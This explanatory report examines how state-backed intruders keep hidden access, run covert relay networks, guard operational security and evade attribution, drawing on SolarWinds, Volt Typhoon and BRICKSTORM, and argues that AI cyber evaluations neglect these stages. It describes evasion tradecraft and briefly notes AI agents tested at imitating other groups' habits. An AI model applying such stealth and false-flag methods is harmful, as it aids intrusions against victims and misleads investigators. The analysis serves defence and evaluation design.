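# Persistence, covert infrastructure and attribution avoidance: what definitions of AI cyber hazard leave out

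## What does a real intrusion campaign involve that a hacking puzzle does not?

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's system. Some intrusions last only hours, while others belong to a campaign, which is one actor's sustained effort toward a goal and can last weeks or years. The groups best known for campaigns are advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-resourced and usually tied to a state. They steal secrets or position themselves to do damage later. The glossary entry *advanced persistent threat* from NIST, the US standards agency, makes endurance part of the definition. Under that definition, an APT pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to what defenders do, and is determined to maintain the level of interaction its work requires.

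Getting in is therefore the start of the work. Much of the rest consists of four skills that intelligence officers would call tradecraft: persistence, covert infrastructure, operational security and attribution avoidance. These skills matter for AI policy because AI developers now test whether their models could help attackers, and most of those tests measure how well a model breaks in. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) concluded that such tests often overlook critical parts of an attack. They listed evasion and persistence among the under-researched phases in which AI models show significant potential.

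### Flags and ranges

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the player breaks into a system or takes a program apart to recover a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Hackers have competed in these contests since the DEFCON convention introduced them in 1993, and *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) divides them into two main types. A Jeopardy contest is a set of separate puzzles, each worth points. In an attack-defence contest, teams guard their own machines while they attack everyone else's.

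Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cybersecurity AI* how their AI agent solved a simple puzzle from a 2025 industrial security contest. The task supplied a suspicious program and forbade the player to run it. The agent searched the readable text inside the file for the word "flag", found the string, and checked that the file contained no other version of it. This took 6 minutes and 38 seconds and earned 400 points.

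A cyber range is a simulated network, larger than a hacking puzzle, in which people practise or measure attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model, describes it as a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. A second range, in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

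Both formats suit automatic scoring. For a CTF, a program compares the agent's answer with the correct string. For a range, it can count how many of the fixed steps the agent completed. No expert has to read what the agent did, so a tester can run the same task many times on many models and get comparable numbers. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason CTFs became a common method.

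Sources differ on how much such scores reveal about real attacks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defends carefully chosen CTFs as a valuable proxy for a model's potential to carry out real attacks. AISI is more reserved, noting that even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, from Irregular, a company that builds tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly describes single-task tests as very useful but insufficient to capture real attacks. Irregular proposes longer scenarios, which help with the chaining problem but can still end as soon as the attacker achieves the objective.

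### Two maps of an intrusion

Defenders have two standard ways of describing what an attacker does, and AI testers have borrowed both. The older is the cyber kill chain, which three Lockheed Martin analysts set out in 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020 reprint). It has seven stages. The attacker researches and picks a target (reconnaissance), builds malicious code into something the target will open (weaponization), gets it there (delivery) and triggers it (exploitation). The attacker then plants a way back in (installation), opens a channel for directing the compromised machine (command and control, or C2) and finally does what they came for, usually stealing data (actions on objectives). It is called a chain because a defender who breaks any one link stops the attack.

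A chain describes an intrusion attempt well but a long stay less well. It shows installation as a stage the attacker passes once, but in a campaign of many months the attacker may have to repeat it many times.

The second map is ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It separates tactics (why an attacker does something) from techniques (how the attacker does it). MITRE released the current version, number 20, on October 13, 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026), the part on corporate networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, and entries on 178 groups and 57 campaigns.

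Four of the fifteen tactics matter most for tradecraft. As MITRE defines them, Persistence is trying to maintain a foothold, Stealth is trying to conceal actions by making them look like normal behaviour, Command and Control is communicating with compromised systems, and Resource Development is preparing whatever the operation will need. Older work refers to Defense Evasion, a tactic that version 19 split into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026). Defense Impairment means breaking security tools so that defenders cannot see, or cannot trust, what is happening. The split is useful here because disabling an alarm takes quite different skills from never setting it off.

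### The four skills

Persistence means keeping access to a system after restarts, password changes, repairs and partial discovery. MITRE's *Persistence* covers restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Partial discovery is the hard case, in which defenders find and close one of the intruder's ways in but miss another.

Covert infrastructure is the set of servers, accounts and relays that carry an intruder's traffic, including the command-and-control (C2) channel, while hiding where that traffic comes from. Someone has to obtain this infrastructure, maintain it and replace the parts that defenders block. Each of these activities can leave records with companies that have no stake in the operation.

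Operational security means not leaving traces that reveal an operation or its operator. Operators often fail at this, for example by reusing a nickname from a private account or by being active only during the office hours of a single time zone.

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, with a stated degree of confidence. To avoid it, an intruder tries to keep investigators from reaching a confident judgement or to lead them to a wrong one. Avoiding attribution is different from avoiding discovery. A victim may find an intrusion within a day and never learn who was behind it, and an intruder who is hard to detect may still be easy to identify once found.

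The two maps cover these skills unevenly:

| Skill | Nearest ATT&CK tactic | Nearest kill chain stage |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Persistence | Installation |
| Covert infrastructure | Resource Development; Command and Control | Command and control |
| Operational security | Stealth, in part | None |
| Attribution avoidance | None | None |

Some actions listed under other headings also hide who the intruder is, so the gaps in the last two rows do not mean that defenders ignore attribution avoidance. But a tester who builds one test per tactic, or one per stage, will not produce a test of attribution avoidance.

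### A flag and a fisheries ministry

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence service wants to read a foreign fisheries ministry's internal papers during eighteen months of treaty talks. Its operator gets in on the first day with a stolen password. A 400-point hacking puzzle could end there, but the operator has to keep that access until the talks finish.

A hacking puzzle takes minutes, while the intrusion at the ministry lasts a year and a half. In that time the ministry replaces laptops, updates servers, makes everyone change passwords and loses the employee whose account the operator used. Any of these routine changes could end the operator's access, even though none is intended to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberPersistBench*, explain why new access is fragile: a session ends when the network connection drops, an unmanaged process disappears when a service restarts, and anything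 that exists only in memory is lost after a reboot. They argue that most existing benchmarks stop before any of this can happen, and so treat a momentary connection and a durable foothold as the same result. Their benchmark gives an AI agent access at the start, then cancels the original credentials, restarts services and reboots machines to see what survives. This is closer to the ministry intrusion than capturing a flag is, although it compresses eighteen months into a short list of scripted disruptions.

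A real campaign also faces opponents who learn, whereas a puzzle file stays the same while the player works on it. At the ministry, these opponents are the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors alerts and responds to intrusions. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine it and find that it exploits a previously unknown flaw. In March the attacker uses the same exploit with new packaging and new delivery infrastructure, which gets past the defences built on the December attempt. By June the defenders can detect and block the attack at every stage from weaponization to C2. All three attempts fail, largely because the attacker reuses old material.

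Few tests include anything like this. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tooling, and it plans to build ranges that include them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want contests to move from Jeopardy boards to attack-defence for much the same reason. They work for a company that promotes its own hacking agent, and their paper has a promotional tone, but the argument about format does not depend on the agent. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also think that relevant tests probably need live defenders, which makes them much more complex and expensive to build.

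Mistakes matter little in a puzzle. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds and usually doesn't lower the score. Chen and colleagues, for example, count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. AISI's ranges also don't penalize actions that would trigger security alerts. At the ministry, one careless search can leave a line in a log that is still there when an analyst looks months later. A slip there can also expose the intruders' other operations. Hutchins and colleagues use the word "indicator" for any information that objectively describes an intrusion, such as a network address or a pattern of traffic. Investigating one indicator often leads to others, and intruders reuse tools and servers across operations to save money.

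Repeated attempts make an agent more likely to solve a puzzle, whereas a longer stay in a network makes an intruder more likely to be caught. Suppose an agent solves a given puzzle on one attempt in five. Over ten independent attempts, it gets the flag at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose the ministry's SOC has a 1% chance per day of finding an intruder who is still undiscovered. The chance of staying hidden for *n* days is 0.99ⁿ, which is 74% after 30 days, 16% after 180, and less than half a percent after the 540 or so days of the talks. For an even chance of lasting to the end, the operator would have to get the daily detection rate down to about 0.13%. A constant rate is a simplification, since an intruder who lies low is harder to spot than one who is copying files, but the chance of staying hidden still falls over time.

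The central difference is the end state. Once a player reaches a flag, nothing that happens afterwards can take it away. The operator at the ministry never reaches a comparable point. On day 300 the service still has the unnoticed access it had on day 1, but only because somebody kept working to maintain it against accidents and people.

Success is therefore harder to define, and harder still to score. In a puzzle, the submitted string either matches the flag or it does not. The service succeeds if it reads the ministry's position before each round of talks, and if the ministry either never finds out or cannot say who did it. The second condition depends on what other people fail to notice. Success also comes in degrees, since an intruder whom the SOC removes in month 14 has still read most of the papers. *StealthBench* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing benchmarks measure what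 agents achieve but not how they achieve it. It has a language model read the full record of an agent's actions and judge how stealthy they were, which is less certain than comparing strings but addresses the right question.

### Where the scores go

Developers use test results to make decisions under frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the framework requires more safeguards, such as closer monitoring of users, limits on who gets access, or stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a framework, and their wording on cyber attacks differs.

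Testers usually want to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what an attacker could do without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where a model lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it makes attacks faster or more numerous. They argue that the main danger is a model reducing the time or expertise needed for stages of an attack that only well-resourced groups could previously manage. Keeping unnoticed access to a ministry for eighteen months seems to be one of those stages.

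Whether a threshold would detect such help depends on the tests behind it. If models improve at breaking in and staying hidden together, a puzzle score can indicate both skills, and the safeguards will take effect at about the right time. Otherwise, a model could be quite useful to a patient spy while still scoring below the threshold.

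## How do intruders keep hidden access for months?

To read the fisheries ministry's papers for eighteen months, the intelligence service has to maintain both its access inside the network and its covert infrastructure outside it. Outsiders learn how intruders do this mainly from what victims, investigators and governments publish after a campaign fails.

Three campaigns are unusually well documented in public. In the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in a Texas company's software updates. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has established long-term access to the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. Suspected Chinese spies have used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder hidden access), against law firms and technology companies.

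### Keeping a way in

Intruders can guard against losing access by keeping a second way in. In *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, report that the intruders typically worked through one infected device and held two or more others in reserve. If defenders found that device, the intruders could carry on from another. The spares help only if a single search won't find them all, and each one is another thing for defenders to find.

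Much therefore depends on where the intruder puts them. The BRICKSTORM group preferred appliances, special-purpose machines such as firewalls. Companies install monitoring software on their laptops and servers, but many appliances can't run it. Yoder and colleagues add that organisations often leave appliances off their equipment lists and outside their central logs. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that this kind of foothold routinely survives both restarts and standard clean-up.

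Ordinary user accounts offer another kind of cover, since someone who logs in with a stolen password looks like the employee it belongs to. Kevin Mandia was chief executive of FireEye, the security company that uncovered the SolarWinds campaign. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), he said that the intruders went for these credentials first. After that, the only sign of them might be what looked like an employee logging in. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) adds that they removed their backdoors once they had legitimate remote access, so they could stay in the network while leaving less evidence.

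Intruders who rely on stolen passwords have to renew their access when those passwords change. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied governments, reports that Volt Typhoon returned to the same victims to steal fresh copies of their password databases. In one case the group probably took copies from three servers over four years, and in another it took the database twice in nine months. Each theft also gave defenders another chance to notice the group.

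Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon works mostly with the administration tools already on the victim's machines, a technique known as "living off the land". CISA says in a fact sheet for executives that the group does not rely on malware to maintain its access, which makes it much harder to detect. A malware scanner has nothing to match, and a real administrator could properly take the same actions. Defenders have to judge from context, such as whether an account suddenly connects to machines its owner never uses.

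To stay hidden, the intruder has to know what normal activity looks like in that organisation. CISA describes the group doing extensive research on each target's network, security measures, key technical staff and typical user behaviour. In some instances the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours, when a login would have looked odd. A group that wants to stay has to do this work separately for each victim and continue it as the organisation changes.

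The easiest precaution is to do very little. Mandia told senators that the intruders in FireEye's own network were active for three hours one day, then absent for a week, then back for a couple of hours, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. CISA likewise found minimal activity from Volt Typhoon once the group had working accounts. This caution slows intruders down, because they can read only a limited amount in a few hours a week. In Mandia's opinion, the SolarWinds group cared more about operational security than about accomplishing its mission, and would vanish as soon as a victim noticed it.

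Other intruders stay and try to keep their access. At one BRICKSTORM victim, Yoder and colleagues found a copy of the backdoor that the intruders had installed on an internal server after the victim began its investigation. It was built to stay inactive until a date months in the future. The intruders were evidently watching the response and preparing to outlast it.

Intruders may keep their access after victims fix the flaw that let them in. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes this happening in a campaign against Microsoft's email servers that was separate from SolarWinds. In the SolarWinds case, FireEye and two other companies switched off the backdoor remotely. FireEye's CEO told two House committees that this did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a victim's network (*Prepared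 Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). Defenders therefore have a reason to find every way in before they close the first one, but waiting leaves the intruder inside for longer.

### Carrying the traffic

Operators connect through relays so that a victim's logs record somebody else's address instead of the operator's. NCSC-UK's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's cybersecurity agency and partners in nine other countries, describes how traffic usually enters the network at one point, passes through several hijacked devices and exits from a device in the same region as the target. An investigator who traces the traffic back one step therefore finds another victim's device.

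The last relay also makes the connection look local. A login to a Texas company from a Texas address attracts less attention than one from Moscow or Beijing. NCSC-UK says China-linked groups use these networks at every stage of an intrusion, and even for ordinary web browsing to research targets.

Intruders can rent relays or hijack them, and the SolarWinds group mostly rented. FireEye found that almost all the rented servers had addresses in the victim's own country, and that in many cases the group used a separate set for each intrusion. With separate sets, an address that one victim finds in its logs won't appear in any other victim's, so one discovery reveals less about the other intrusions. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Senate committee that this had made it harder to work out how far the campaign extended.

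The arrangement takes a lot of work to set up, and each hosting company has some record of who opened an account and how they paid. The group had also named its servers after real machines in the victims' networks so that they would blend in, but FireEye found that anyone scanning the public internet could see those names. A company could search for its own machine names and find servers it didn't own.

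Hijacked devices are mostly home and small-office routers, along with cameras, video recorders and other equipment that few people update. NCSC-UK reports a major shift towards networks of such devices in recent years and believes that most China-linked groups now use them. According to the Justice Department, a unit of Russia's military intelligence agency also concealed its activities using a network of hundreds of routers, which a January 2024 operation neutralised.

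The intruder pays no rent for the relays, and their addresses belong to people with no connection to the intruder. Several groups may share one network, so an address no longer points to a particular group. Some networks also have legitimate customers, whose traffic mixes with the spies'. A specialist often does the work of finding vulnerable devices, infecting them and keeping the network running. Cisco Talos, a security research team, tracks one group that most likely builds relay networks for other groups. A Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, ran a network called Raptor Train that infected more than 200,000 devices.

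Intruders lose both kinds of relay over time as owners replace old routers or install updates, defenders block addresses they have seen before, and hosting companies close accounts. Computer Weekly reported Mandiant's finding that an address in one of these networks may last as little as 31 days, and that the contractors who run the networks seem to compete on how quickly they can replace lost relays. At that rate, an eighteen-month operation would use about 17 addresses to keep one relay position filled.

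Governments can also remove a large part of a network at once. In 2024, US authorities disrupted Raptor Train under a court order, although its operators tried to stop them, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. TechTarget (2024) reported that an earlier operation took down hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon had been using. Operators reduce this risk by spreading relays across many countries. CyberScoop notes that this limits any one country's ability to shut them down.

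| Choice | Money | Labour | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers, a separate set per victim | Rent for every server | New accounts and servers for each victim | Hosting companies hold records, but losing one set reveals little about other victims |
| Hijacked devices, run by the intruders | Little or no rent | Finding, infecting and replacing devices | Device owners and courts can remove relays, and the control servers may lead to the intruders |
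| Shared network, run by a contractor | Whatever the contractor charges | Little for the intruders, a lot for the contractor | Sharing blurs who is responsible, but one takedown can affect several groups |

In practice the categories overlap. MITRE's *FLORAHOX Activity* describes a network that combines hijacked devices with rented servers and serves several groups. NCSC-UK calls covert networks low-cost but gives no prices, so their costs can be compared only roughly. The labour involved is easier to see because contractors have built businesses on it, which suggests that a spy agency would rather pay for this work than do it itself.

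### Three campaigns

SolarWinds found that intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019. That month, they tested whether they could insert harmless code into Orion, which companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Malicious code went out in Orion updates between March and June 2020. The intruders were still undetected in June, when they removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

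FireEye discovered the intruders by following up an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but this employee had not registered one. About a hundred people then investigated. When every other lead ran out, they took apart the SolarWinds software, going through more than a million lines of low-level code, and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020, about 23 months after the intruders had got into that company.

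Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the infected updates, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through those updates. The victims of the wider campaign included nine US government agencies, according to CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*. The intruders took emails, documents and source code. They also stole tools from FireEye that the company used to test its customers' defences. According to GAO, some agencies had preserved less data than others, which limited the evidence that investigators could collect.

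Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate committee that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the operation. Microsoft estimated that number from the engineering it could see, and it covers the whole operation, not just the work of staying hidden. Few criminal groups could match even a tenth of it.

Volt Typhoon has stayed longer and, as far as investigators can tell, taken less. While responding to incidents, CISA and its partners found signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Security companies' observations matched theirs. The group first came to wide public attention in May 2023, when the agencies and industry partners published a joint warning.

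The group's victims include organisations in the continental United States and in Guam. The US agencies judge with high confidence that it is preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis or war, and CISA doesn't think espionage explains its choice of targets. In one confirmed case it had reached one industrial control system and was in a position to move to a second. The harm CISA describes is therefore mostly potential, and most of the operation consists of keeping access, to a water utility for example, until somebody wants to use it.

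Yoder and colleagues found that intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign went undetected for 393 days on average. Mandiant had been responding to these intrusions since March 2025. Officials later warned that dozens of organisations were affected and that the activity went back at least three years, according to CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware*. The intruders copied source code and read the email of selected people, including developers, system administrators and people whose work touched on Chinese economic or intelligence interests. Yoder and colleagues think such material could help the intruders find new software flaws and reach the victims' customers.

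Several customers found the backdoor by scanning old backups, which still held a copy even where the intruders had deleted it from the live machine. It was often impossible to establish how the intruders had first got in, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. By the time anyone looked, the record of the break-in had been gone for most of a year.

### Dwell time and the odds of staying hidden

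Those durations measure different things: one company's experience, the longest stays of a group, and an average over many victims. The usual summary statistic is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

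The overall figure is low in large part because some criminals want the victim to know about the intrusion. Ransomware groups lock up data and demand payment, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, compared with 14% across all cases. When attackers reveal themselves, dwell time measures how quickly they finished and is a poor measure of how well the defenders were watching.

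A larger problem is that dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody has found. If victims found half of all intrusions, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and never found the other half, the published median would still be 14 days. The 2025 figures also omit any intrusion that began in 2025 but isn't found until 2028. Mandiant's sample is narrower still because it includes only the cases that Mandiant investigated.

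This makes changes in the median hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long-term espionage and North Korean workers. But the median could also rise if defenders got better at finding intruders who had been hiding for years, because those old cases would then enter the statistics.

Estimated entry dates are also uncertain, and probably too late, because investigators can only date an intrusion from the earliest evidence that survives. In January 2021, SolarWinds put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. By May it had found evidence going back to about January 2019, which added about eight months to the estimated dwell time.

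With those limits in mind, a simple model shows how far a patient spy has to depart from the typical case. Let *h* be the daily detection rate, which was 1% in the fisheries ministry example. If *h* is constant, the chance of staying hidden for *T* days is

S(*T*) = exp(−*hT*).

For small rates, this gives almost the same answers as the day-by-day calculation in that example. The median is the time at which *S* falls to one half, so *h* equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median. A median of 14 days implies a daily rate of 0.693/14, or about 0.05. An even chance of lasting 300 days requires a daily rate of 0.693/300, or about 0.0023, roughly 21 times lower.

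| Median time hidden | Implied daily rate | Chance of lasting 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all Mandiant cases, 2025) | 0.050 | about 1 in 2.8 million |
| 122 days (Mandiant's espionage cases) | 0.0057 | 18% |
| 300 days (the target) | 0.0023 | 50% |

Real groups do reach the target. If the daily detection rate *h* is constant, intruders stay hidden for an average of 1/*h* days, so the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days implies a rate of about 0.0025. An even chance of lasting five years, as Volt Typhoon did at some victims, would require a rate of about 0.0004. Both figures are based on intruders who were eventually caught, and those still hidden may have lower rates.

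The first row of the table cannot be a fair description of all intruders, because it gives them all the same detection rate. If only one in 2.8 million lasted 300 days, Mandiant would hardly have encountered a whole series of intrusions that lasted over a year. Suppose instead that 80% of intruders are careless and last a median of about ten days, while 20% are careful and last a median of 122. The median for the whole group is still about 14 days, but about one intruder in 27 now lasts 300 days. Careless intruders are caught sooner, so careful ones make up a growing share of those who remain, and the average detection rate falls over time even though no individual intruder has become better at hiding.

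An individual's rate also changes from day to day, but the formula still works with the sum of the daily rates in place of *hT*. A quiet day might carry a rate of 0.001, and a day spent copying a mail server 0.4. That one day adds as much risk as 400 quiet ones, which is why intruders spend so much time doing nothing. Breaking in, stealing a new set of passwords and replacing a lost backdoor also carry high rates, so an intruder who often has to repair their access cannot keep the total low.

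Some of the risk of detection is outside the intruder's control. The SolarWinds group could have made no mistakes at any other victim and still have been exposed by one phone registration at FireEye. On December 13, 2020, FireEye published signs that others could use to recognise the backdoor, which raised the daily chance of detection at every remaining victim at once.

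## How are intrusions traced to their authors, and how do intruders avoid it?

Suppose the fisheries ministry's SOC finds the intruder in month 14. The SOC can close the backdoors and change the passwords, but it still doesn't know who has been reading the ministry's papers.

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. At the ministry, the machine might be a hijacked router in the same city, the person an intelligence officer, and the responsible party a government on the other side of the treaty talks. Blocking the traffic requires only the machine's address, but a prosecutor has to identify the person, and a foreign minister has to know which government was responsible.

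### What the intruder wants to avoid

An intruder may want to go unnoticed, to stay anonymous once the intrusion is discovered, or to have somebody else blamed. These aims require different precautions, which can conflict.

Custom-built malware helps an intruder remain unnoticed because scanners have no record of it. Once defenders find it, however, its rare code can help identify its author. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both, because the two shared important components that were not widely available. A common hacking tool reveals much less about its user, but defenders are more likely to recognise it.

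An intruder who wants somebody else blamed has to leave misleading evidence for investigators to find. A spy who hopes to stay undetected for eighteen months benefits from that evidence only if the intrusion is discovered. The tactic suits sabotage better, since the victim will notice the attack anyway.

Covering one's tracks takes time and rarely works perfectly. Rid and Buchanan point out that the effort an attacker puts into it can also suggest how skilled they are and how much they fear reprisal.

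### What investigators go on

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technical analysts work out how the intrusion happened, operational analysts test competing explanations of what the attackers were doing, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because analysts can learn from a server's logs how somebody got in, but seldom why.

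| Evidence | What it can indicate | How easily an intruder can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and code | Shared authors or suppliers | Easily, if the intruder has a sample to copy |
| Infrastructure | Links between operations, and who rented the servers | With some difficulty, since it means controlling another group's servers |
| TTPs (habits of behaviour) | A known group | One habit easily, a whole campaign with difficulty |
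| Working hours and language | Time zone and native language | Easily |
| Choice of victims | Who would want the information or the damage | With difficulty, since the intruder still has to attack the real targets |
| Human and signals intelligence | Who ordered or carried out the operation | With great difficulty |

Rid and Buchanan themselves rate working hours and language as easy to fake. The other ratings are rougher and depend on what the intruder would have to control to fake the evidence.

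Investigators can link one intrusion to another through reused code and servers, but shared code may only mean that two groups have the same supplier. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are harder to copy than code, because an imitator has to keep up another group's habits while getting their own work done. Researchers have already had AI agents try this, however. Hosting companies may hold useful records, and so may the company whose AI model an intruder uses.

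In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers, American prosecutors alleged that the officers set their command-and-control infrastructure to check for instructions only during certain hours and switched it off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The schedule matched business hours in Shanghai. Anyone could adopt a Shanghai schedule, so analysts mostly use working hours to corroborate a suspicion they already have.

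The choice of victims also narrows the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan mention a spying program whose code contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would interest few criminals. At the fisheries ministry, the obvious suspects are the governments taking part in the talks. An intruder could break into irrelevant organisations as decoys, but would still have to break into the ministry.

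Intelligence agencies can also look outside the victim's network. In 1998, American officials discovered a series of intrusions, later called Moonlight Maze, at the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources, and old aerial and satellite images of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They used this evidence to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

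### From evidence to confidence

Security companies usually begin by grouping similar intrusions without naming anyone. Palo Alto Networks sorts activity into clusters, temporary groups and formally named actors, and scores each piece of evidence for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* requires several kinds of evidence to agree, because anyone can reuse infrastructure, buy malware or copy the messages that lure victims.

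Bayes' rule shows why agreement between different kinds of evidence matters. A piece of evidence changes the odds that a suspect is responsible as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | suspect did it) / P(evidence | someone else did it).

Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that North Korea carried out an attack. They then find a technical fingerprint that appears in North Korean malware 90% of the time and in other malware, by accident, once in 10,000 times. The fingerprint is 9,000 times as likely to appear in North Korean malware as in other malware (0.9/0.0001), so the odds that North Korea was responsible rise to 1,000 to 1.

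Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that another attacker would plant the fingerprint. The bottom of the fraction rises to about 0.05, the fraction falls to about 18, and the odds are only 2 to 1. A closer match wouldn't help, because a good forger copies the fingerprint exactly. Ten more fingerprints might not help much either if one forger could have planted them all. Evidence that the forger could not have controlled, such as an intercepted phone call, would help.

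Real investigators rarely have such numbers. Rid and Buchanan argue that no technical routine can calculate an attribution, and they criticise formal models that suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They prefer verbal estimates with the uncertainty stated explicitly. In the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, for example, the NCSC assessed "with high confidence" that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was "almost certainly responsible" for one attack. "Almost certainly" describes how likely the NCSC thinks it is that the GRU was responsible, and "high confidence" describes how good it considers the basis for that estimate.

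Analysts can also reach the conclusion they expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them. The names companies give to groups may make such assumptions harder to revisit. Google builds the suspected origin into the name, with "Castle" for China and "Relic" for Russia, so everyone who uses the name repeats the judgement. According to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025), the same group can have several names partly because companies see different victims.

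### How operators give themselves away

Most of the convincing public evidence that Rid and Buchanan examined came from operators who made a mistake or didn't think about the traces they left. In 2014, a CrowdStrike researcher was tracking a hacker who called himself "cpyy". Registration data connected the nickname to Chen Ping, who had blogs and an online photo album. A folder labelled "office" contained pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. The researcher matched the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

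Chen had failed to keep his private life separate from his work. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, made a similar mistake. He advertised the site under a username he also used to ask for technical help, and that request included an email address containing his real name.

A single lapse can make an intruder traceable. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, usually connected to its chat system through Tor, a service that hides a user's address. He once forgot to use it, and the FBI, which had compromised the chat system, got his real address. After the people running Duqu were exposed, they deleted files from their servers, but in a way that let investigators recover them.

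Rid and Buchanan observe that attackers have to succeed every time to avoid attribution, while defenders have to succeed only once, the reverse of what people often say about attack and defence. If the operator at the fisheries ministry had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a revealing mistake each day, the chance of at least one over 540 days would be about 42%. Mistakes made before the operation can also reveal who an intruder is, as Chen's photographs show. Rid and Buchanan expect large organisations with experienced staff and standard procedures to make fewer mistakes than lone activists, so good operational security may depend as much on management as on technical skill.

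### Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. It also stopped the lifts at one ski resort. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found similarities to the work of Chinese, North Korean and Russian groups.

Some of these links were weak. Cisco Talos examined one company's finding that the malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool that a Chinese group had used. That tool was based on free software that anyone could download, which was a simpler explanation for the overlap. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, named no culprit and warned that such a mixture of similarities might be deliberate.

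The evidence against North Korea looked much stronger. The tools programmers use to build software can leave a hidden record of themselves in the finished file. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that this record in Olympic Destroyer's file-deleting component exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection.

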